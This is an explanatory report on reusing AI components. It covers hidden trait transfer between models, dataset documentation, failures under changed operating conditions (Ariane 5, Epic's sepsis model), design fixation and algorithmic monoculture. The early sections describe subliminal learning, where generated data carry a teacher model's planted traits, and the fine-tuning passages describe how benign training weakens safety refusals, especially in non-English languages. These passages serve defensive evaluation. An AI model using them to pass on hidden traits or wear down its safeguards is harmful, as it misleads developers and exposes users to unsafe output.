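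Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student receiving the same background instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

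The effect also occurs with ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student model on faithful paraphrases written by a model with a preference for dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight further kinds of fine-tuning task and presents a method that prevented it without reducing task performance. Testing a student only for the teacher's trait may miss transfer, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related traits instead.

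Most of these experiments deliberately planted a strong preference, usually for an animal, so they don't show how often ordinary generated data carry a harmful trait. A developer can reduce the risk by generating data with a model from a different family than the one being trained. With data generated by someone else, this works only if they recorded which model they used.

### Dataset documentation as a remedy

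Sambasivan and colleagues give examples of how good records can prevent data loss. One medical robotics team lost four months of data because details were missing and collaborators had changed the format. An aquaculture team had taken careful notes while collecting data in a Nordic sea. When a fault appeared later, a note of when they had stopped for lunch helped them find the cause and save much of the dataset.

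Several standard forms exist for such records. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and its intended uses. Mahari and colleagues provide a tool that generates a "Data Provenance Card", which lists the sources, creators, licences and languages of all the datasets in a collection. The card helps developers who train on hundreds of datasets and can't describe each one separately.

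The evidence that documentation prevents failures is still weak. The aquaculture case is one team's account, and the licence audit shows that experts can recover missing information, but not that developers then build better systems. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of developers the same dataset, with several known faults, and giving only one group a datasheet. They could then count the faults each group found before training a model.

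Documentation would probably help most with facts that nobody can recover from the data. A datasheet for the university's emails could record that the shop handled urgent problems by telephone, which would keep the company from training on the wrong cases. Documentation would probably help less with wrong labels, since a developer can find many of them by checking a sample. For generated data, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced it and testing that model for unwanted traits, because filtering out text related to those traits appears insufficient.

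## Reuse under operating conditions the component was not built for

Good documentation shows a developer how a component was made and tested, but a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Operating conditions are the inputs, users, hardware and surroundings a component runs with, and reuse nearly always changes some of them. This helps explain why careful programming alone does not easily solve the problem of uncertain operating conditions, which 11 of 28 respondents in the 2019 survey reported as a moderate or major difficulty.

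### Four kinds of change

Suppose a delivery company has a model that detects damaged parcels in photographs taken at its returns desk. Another team wants to reuse it on the main conveyor belt.

| What changes | Returns desk | Conveyor belt | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sharp photographs of parcels standing still | Blurred photographs of moving parcels | The model misses small tears |
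| Frequency of cases | 20% of parcels are damaged | 2% are damaged | Most alarms are false |
| Surroundings | The computer has two seconds for each parcel | It has a tenth of a second | The program skips some parcels |
| Use | A clerk looks again at each parcel that sets off an alarm | The belt sends those parcels straight back to the sender | A false alarm delays a customer's delivery |

A change in inputs can make the model less accurate. A change in how often damage occurs alters how far people can trust an alarm, even if the model detects damage as well as before. Changed surroundings can stop a good model from working properly, and a changed use can make a previously harmless error expensive. Fine-tuning on blurred photographs would help with the inputs, but it wouldn't make it more sensible to return parcels without a second check.

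### False alarms when cases become rarer

The effect of frequency is easy to underestimate. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of damaged parcels, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it raises none for 90% of undamaged ones. For 1,000 parcels, the results are:

| | Returns desk (20% damaged) | Conveyor belt (2% damaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged parcels | 200 | 20 |
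| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Undamaged parcels | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | **180 of 260 (69%)** | **18 of 116 (16%)** |

In general, if *p* is the share of positive cases, the share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The detector classifies 90% of parcels correctly in both places, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On the belt, a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. For 69% of alarms there to be correct, the team would have to cut false alarms from 98 to 8, which requires a specificity of 99.2%. The team could raise the score needed to trigger an alarm, but the detector would then miss more damaged parcels.

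Rarer damage also makes a parcel without an alarm less likely to be damaged. On the belt, two of the 884 parcels without an alarm are damaged (0.2%), compared with 20 of 740 at the returns desk (2.7%). The team could therefore rely on the detector to let parcels through on the belt, but not to reject them.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. That software was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

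One function of the software aligned the inertial reference system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could restart the countdown quickly if they had to stop it in its last seconds. They had done this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the function, but engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

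The function converted several numbers to a format that could hold only a limited range. The developers had identified seven variables that might not fit and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including one related to horizontal velocity, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed these values would stay well within range. The values did so on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value related to it exceeded the limit.

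The backup computer shut down first. The active one followed about 0.05 seconds later, because it ran the same software. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The designers had included a backup to protect against random hardware faults, but a backup can't help with a design fault that both units share. Likewise, running two copies of the same reused model doesn't help with an input that the model gets wrong.

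Engineers had rigorously tested the unit for environmental factors, beyond the levels they expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit under that trajectory. Engineers simulated the whole flight with software in place of the real unit. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it.

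Newly written software might have had other faults. But Ariane 4's successful flights did not show that the function could handle velocities Ariane 4 never reached while the function was running. An engineer who knew Ariane 5's trajectory could at least have found the limit by reading the code, whereas developers mostly have to find a trained model's limits by testing it.

### The Epic sepsis model

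Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in about 12% of them. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received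 antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have been most useful.

The two tests measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model with cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted each case as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

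This is largely a change of use, as described above. A model can score well by recognising patients doctors are already treating, but a hospital that wants an early warning needs it to find patients doctors are not yet treating.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. But the results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

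In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

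| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of its alerts were correct.

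A hospital can't use its sepsis rate alone to predict what share of alerts will be correct, because the model's specificity can also differ between hospitals. The parcel example left this out by assuming that specificity stays the same. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, yet a larger share of alerts was correct there than at Michigan because the model's specificity was much higher. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on patients who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it in hospital, who tend to have more complicated illnesses.

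A hospital can't copy another hospital's score threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Each site had trained its own version of the model, so the same score could correspond to different risks at the two sites.

The second version's usefulness also depended on how quickly each hospital could provide a blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without one. The researchers had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan for this reason, so their accuracy figures leave out patients whom the model could not have helped.

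Epic said that in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Why fine-tuning requires new tests

Developers often respond to new conditions by fine-tuning a model, as these hospitals did. This can make the model more accurate, but it also changes the weights, so earlier test results, including the publisher's scores, are only a rough guide to how the fine-tuned model performs. For example, fine-tuning a language model to summarise legal contracts may also change how it answers medical questions, because the same weights contribute to both.

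The same applies to safety training, in which publishers teach a model to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. This matters little for the email sorter, which can only output categories, but a lot for a model that writes answers to the public. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this.

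*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that a modest change can undo it. A model may also tend to return to what it learned in its much longer pre-training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as a form of forgetting. Fine-tuning two language models on mathematics, sentiment analysis or code made attempts to obtain harmful answers succeed more often.

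In the largest of these experiments, the effect varied greatly. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small language models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, translated into nine languages. They tested the models with 440 unsafe requests. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer requests in most languages, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged it.

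When researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English, the model generally complied with fewer unsafe requests in English but with far more in the language of the fine-tuning. Testing only in English could therefore have been misleading. A company that adapts a model for Portuguese customers needs to repeat the safety tests in Portuguese.

Longer training can give a more reassuring result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should fine-tune models to do a task well, as a company would, instead of choosing settings arbitrarily. They trained four models for five passes through the data. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally increased over the first two passes and then declined. By the end, both models with eight billion weights were about as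 safe as at the start, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe. Hawkins and colleagues concentrated on models trained for a single pass, where they found the strongest effects, so the two studies are less contradictory than they appear.

Measurement errors also account for some apparent losses of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, and these models sometimes answered dangerous requests with a single letter. The program that judged the answers rated many of these as unsafe, although a single letter could not help anyone carry out the request.

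An experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when it does not damage the model. Training a model to summarise news in English, Korean and Chinese improved its summary score by about eight points, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. In a related experiment with a different fine-tune, random changes to the weights, equal in overall size to those made by fine-tuning, had no detectable effect. The content of the training therefore seems to matter, not just how much the weights change.

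Results for medical models are also mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure. It made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, while the original did so in six. With so few pairs, this difference in bias could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and fell in three others.

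Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe, and a developer can't reliably predict which, or by how much, so it makes sense to run the same safety tests before and after. *SafeTune* (2026) presents software that does this by averaging refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. It separately counts refusals of harmless requests that only sound alarming, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The software also offers ways to repair a model that has become less safe, such as adjusting its weights or repeating the fine-tuning with safeguards.

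### Stating the intended conditions

A component's maker can help later users by stating the conditions the component was built for. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the specification of the inertial reference system did not mention the limits that resulted from the system's design. If it had, engineers could have noticed that Ariane 5's trajectory exceeded them. The board recommended making all restrictions on use explicit and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

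EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, also calls for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask where that domain ends and what the system should not be used for. It also suggests asking whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the training data are representative, and how the operator will detect declining performance.

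These requirements are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its broader guidance.

Turning a general description into testable conditions is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving conditions for a learned component from assumptions about the whole system. Suppose a model must recognise runways from an aircraft's camera in "normal visibility". Its developers need ranges for distance, viewing angle, rain, sunlight and runway type. Dividing each into four levels gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination with 100 images would require more than 100,000 images. The developers will probably have to test some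 combinations thoroughly and others lightly, and they should report which ones they tested in each way.

A statement for the parcel detector could be much shorter. It could specify still photographs from the returns desk, a damage rate of 10 to 30%, two seconds of computing time per parcel, and a clerk who checks every alarm. The conveyor-belt team would see at once that its plan breaks all four conditions. The detector might still work on the belt, but the team would know what to test.

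Developers may not pay much attention to whether a component will work under conditions it was not built for. The 22 practitioners surveyed for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* considered reusability and the ability to work in a related domain to be among the five least important of 30 attributes. They also rated both among the more difficult to test.

### Local tests and monitoring

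A statement of the conditions a component was built for helps a developer decide whether to try it, but only a test on local data can show how well it works there. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospitals trained the model on their own records, then ran it for nearly six months, scoring patients in real time without showing clinicians the scores. This tested the model under realistic conditions without affecting treatment.

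The model's AUC depended on the definition of sepsis and on which patients the researchers counted. Across 198,494 visits, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three established definitions. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, it was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Many of the people who went home were probably easy to recognise as low-risk, which would have raised the overall AUC. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients.

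Conditions can differ even within one hospital. In the same test, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found a possible reason in another hospital, where 95.1% of the clinical measurements were statistically associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 37.7% in intensive care. Different patient numbers may explain part of the gap between these percentages, since weak associations are easier to detect in larger groups.

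A local test needs many labelled examples when the cases of interest are rare. If the conveyor-belt team labels 1,000 random parcels, about 20 will be damaged. If the detector finds 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval by Wilson's method runs from 70 to 97%. The team can narrow this range by collecting more damaged parcels for the test. It must then measure the damage rate separately, because the test set no longer has the usual proportion of damaged parcels.

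Conditions can also change after a successful test, so developers need to monitor the component in use. The number of alarms is easy to track, but it isn't enough to tell whether the parcels or the detector changed. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the parcel detector raises alarms for 26% of parcels when 20% are damaged and for 11.6% when 2% are. A sudden fall from 26% to 11.6% could therefore mean that damage has become rarer, or that 20% of parcels are still damaged and a dirty camera has reduced sensitivity to 18% (0.18 × 200 + 80 = 116 alarms per 1,000 parcels). To distinguish these cases, someone has to inspect a random sample of parcels, including ones that set off no alarm.

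Monitoring is harder when people act on the model's output. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, the patient may then meet a definition of sepsis that relies on those orders. The alert will seem correct partly because the doctor responded to it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels at all four sites. Silent testing avoids the problem, but only until the hospital wants doctors to use the model.

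### Models without clear boundaries

These remedies work only if someone can describe the intended conditions. Users can give a general-purpose language model almost any text, in many languages and for purposes its publisher never considered. One practitioner surveyed for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* said that machine-learning systems "are being pushed into wider domains and environments" and face a "potentially uncountable set of failures". If that is right, any description of the intended conditions that a publisher gives will be either too vague to help or so narrow that every user will ignore it.

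This is a good objection to expecting a complete statement from the model's publisher, but a weaker one when a developer is building a particular product. The company with the email sorter knows which languages its customers use, what categories it needs and what happens to an email with a low score. It can state and test those conditions even if the underlying model can also write poetry. EASA's questions likewise concern the function and boundaries of a particular system.

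The objection is harder to answer for a public chatbot or a coding agent because users decide what to ask. The developer can still list the tasks and languages tested and describe everything else as untested. The developer can also block some uses and sample real requests to find common ones that the tests missed, but these steps will not reveal every rare failure.

When a team reuses an AI component under conditions it was not built for, controlling what happens to the output may be more practical than predicting every input. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own formal approval if people or other systems fully and independently verify its results. A team can accept more uncertainty about a coding agent if the agent's changes always go through review and thorough tests. If the agent can change a live system directly, the team should restrict it to tasks they have tested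 it on.

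## Whether reuse hinders new ideas

Developers who reuse a component also adopt its makers' approach to the problem. In the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, a quarter of respondents rated hindering new ideas as a moderate or major drawback of reuse. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how many designs a team considered or how original they were.

The complaint can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

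| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse narrows what a team tries | The number, variety and quality of the team's designs | Similar teams without the reusable part |
| Reuse narrows what a whole field tries | The variety of approaches across many teams | The same field with less reuse |
| Reuse makes many systems fail alike | How often the systems fail on the same cases | The rate expected if they failed independently |

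Reuse could hinder new ideas in one way but not in another. For example, each team might try more designs than before, while all the teams try the same ones.

### How a reused part steers a team

A reused part can shape a design through its interface. Suppose the email sorter's model returns one category for each email. The team then designs an inbox for each category and a weekly report that counts the emails in each. An email from a customer who wants a refund and is reporting a dangerous fault goes to only one inbox, although the team never decided that an email should have only one topic. Without the model, they might have considered a system that lists every request in an email or drafts a reply.

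Effort already spent can also keep a team from changing its plans. Suppose the team has spent 20 days adapting the model and needs five more to finish, when someone proposes the reply-drafting system, which would take 12 days. The team can't recover the 20 days either way, so the new idea is worth pursuing if its advantages justify seven extra days. People who also count the 20 days may reject it. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect.

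Viswanathan and Linsey (2013), in *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation*, had some people sketch their ideas and others build them in metal, which was quick, or in plastic, which was slow. They concluded that the time spent building was vital in keeping people attached to their first ideas, and that building did not inherently have this effect. If this carries over to software, a reused model might restrict a team less than one it built itself, because a team that has spent 20 days adapting a model has less to give up than one that has spent 100 days building one.

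Attachment to familiar ideas is called design fixation, and researchers have measured it in experiments since the early 1990s. According to *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Jansson and Smith gave two groups the same design problem but showed an example solution to only one. The groups produced about the same number of designs, but those from the group that saw the example resembled it more. In a later experiment, the example also reduced flexibility and originality.

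Later studies complicate this result. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel. Solutions that copied more from the examples also tended to be better. The benefits were greater with fewer and less common examples, perhaps because an unusual example leads people to explore one remote area in depth. The most popular models on a hub are common examples almost by definition, so they may bring smaller benefits.

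Individual results vary widely around these averages. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with similar designs, found great variety in their methods and results. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) reports that fixation also depends on the profession and on how the task is worded. Design experiments also differ from reuse in that their examples are only suggestions, whereas a reused component becomes part of the product.

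### A programming contest with reusable code

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the closest experiment to software reuse. The researchers randomly divided 733 people into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a fast and accurate program for analysing gene sequences. In one group, everyone's code stayed private. In another, members could read and reuse any code as soon as someone submitted it. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared it in the second. Experts identified which of ten techniques each program combined.

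| | Private | Private, then shared | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group that shared throughout tried 30% fewer approaches than the private group but produced the best program. It tried fewer partly because it made fewer submissions. Per submission, it tried more than twice as many approaches as the private group (19 approaches in 99 submissions, compared with 27 in 319).

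Boudreau and Lakhani also measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of each approach. The index was 0.099 in the private group, equivalent to about ten equally popular approaches, and 0.149 in the sharing group, equivalent to about seven. If each submission were an independent choice, the sharing group's smaller number of submissions would have raised its index only to about 0.105. Submissions by the same person aren't independent, so chance could explain more of the difference, but the sharing group probably did converge on fewer approaches.

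Only one group worked under each set of rules, so a single early breakthrough that others copied could account for much of the gain in the best score. Sharing also reduced effort. Members of the sharing group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the private group, perhaps because rivals could use their code at once. This disincentive matters less for a developer who downloads someone else's finished model. The researchers warn that the higher score may not generalise, since people who build on each other's work can settle on an inferior approach.

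Design contests show a similar trade-off. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that contests in which designers can see the leading entries produce better work on average but much less original work than contests in which they can't.

The group that shared only in the second week had the highest median score and tried nearly as many approaches as the private group. A software team could follow the same order by having each developer sketch a solution before anyone searches a model hub. The sketches might take a day, so the team would lose little time if the experiment's result turned out to be due to chance.

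### Concentration on a few model families

A whole field can lose variety even if each team benefits from reuse. *FocusGen* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made it more alike. For reused models, the closest measure of this loss is how many teams build on the same ones.

*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats this figure and argues that this concentration magnifies the effects of a few publishers' design decisions.

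The figure probably covers a larger number of models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, also give 49.6%, but for 2,875 models. They combined lists of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Those 2,875 models would still be only about 0.15% of the 1.88 million then on the hub.

Longpre and colleagues found that model downloads had become less concentrated among a few developers over the longer term. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. The share going to developers outside the top 20 later rose from about 20% to more than half, even though the researchers credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original. Their data end in August 2025, and they warn that downloads could become concentrated again, this time around DeepSeek and Qwen.

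Reuse of language models seems to have become concentrated in a few model families. According to *The ATOM Report*, Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share for Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Other measures show less concentration. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives in total and 82,506 for Google's models, though Alibaba gave Fortune a figure twice as high for Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model use in January 2026, at 31% and 27%.

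These figures show which models developers build on, but not whether they have fewer ideas. The thousands of Qwen derivatives could each do something different, or many could do the same few things. The leading family changed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen in little more than two years, so developers evidently can switch. But all three use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, so these switches don't show that the field is exploring different architectures.

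### Ideas that suit the available tools

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Suppose a new type of network needs 10% fewer calculations than a transformer, but today's chips perform them at only a third of the speed. The new network will take 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as long to run. Researchers may abandon it, and chip makers will have no reason to support it.

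Reusable software can have the same effect, because libraries make common architectures easier to use than unusual ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps. The paper warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect this method even if it is better in the long run. It also acknowledges that shared hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work.

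*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widespread, which gives manufacturers a reason to make those chips. This is more realistic for a large laboratory than for a small team that has to use the chips it can rent.

Hooker's historical examples show that poorly suited tools can delay a good idea, but they can't show how many good ideas the field is missing now, because abandoned ideas leave little to measure. Researchers could test particular cases by giving a neglected architecture the same software optimisation and training budget as a transformer.

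### One screening model or two

Reuse can also lead different systems to make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when organisations that make decisions about the same people share models or data. Suppose two employers screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 100 of them.

| | One shared model | Two independent models |
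|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected by exactly one employer | 0 | 180 |
| Rejected by both | 100 | 10 |

The models are equally accurate, but ten times as many qualified people get no interview if the employers share one. Bommasani and colleagues measure this with the ratio

share of people rejected by everyone / product of the individual rejection rates.

Here the ratio is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10 for the shared model and 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 for the independent ones. If the shared model made half as many mistakes, 50 people would still get no interview. It would have to wrongly reject only 1% of applicants to leave as few people without an interview as the independent models do, although it would make fewer mistakes in total at any error rate below 10%.

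Bommasani and colleagues trained models for related tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job and whether the person has health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records were generally more likely to fail the same individuals than models trained on separate samples, though the two groups of models were almost equally accurate.

Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on the same photographs failed together more often than models adapted from a shared one. The researchers suspect that the shared model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the photographs. Among the adapted models, failures overlapped more when the researchers trained only a small classifier on the shared model's output than when they fine-tuned all the shared model's weights.

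### How sharing can hurt employers

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared model can also leave employers that use it worse off, even if it is more accurate than what they used before. In their main setup, two employers hire one person each. Each employer either makes its own ranking of the applicants, with its own mistakes, or uses an algorithmic ranking available to both. The employers then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

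Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's statistical models, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. If each such pair halves the probability of a private ranking, private rankings put the best applicant first 57% of the time. The table gives the average value of the people hired.

| Ranking | Best applicant ranked first | First hire | Second hire | Total |
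|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private rankings | 57% | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| Shared, equally accurate | 57% | 1.429 | 1.000 | 2.429 |
| Shared, slightly more accurate | 60% | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

With private rankings, the second employer hires from a separate list, which may correct a mistake in the first, whereas with a shared ranking it gets the next name on the same list. Each employer still does better by choosing the more accurate shared ranking, whatever the other does. But when both choose it, their hires are slightly worse overall than with private rankings.

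The loss in this example is only 0.2%, and it disappears if the shared ranking puts the best applicant first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%. They also describe a pattern of errors for which sharing makes no difference, and cases in which an employer does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The model therefore shows that sharing a ranking can cause harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is usual or large.

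Later papers are more reassuring about monoculture, meaning reliance on a single algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if employers use the ranking strategically instead of all interviewing the top applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) attributes the danger to a lack of independent information rather than to sharing itself, since a shared system can average many independent estimates. As the number of estimates grows, the chance that employers hire only the best applicants approaches 100%.

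### Correlated errors in language models

Models provide more independent information when they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

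Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 75% of each model's errors fall on one option and the rest are split evenly between two other wrong options, two models that err independently will agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of the time when both are wrong. The 60% agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. In the larger set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. This supports the claim that shared components lead to shared errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from test questions whose official answer is wrong, because several good models may all give the true answer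 and be counted as sharing an error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. This measure overstates shared flaws. Two forecasters who always answer "about 50%" will both be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they never use the same information.

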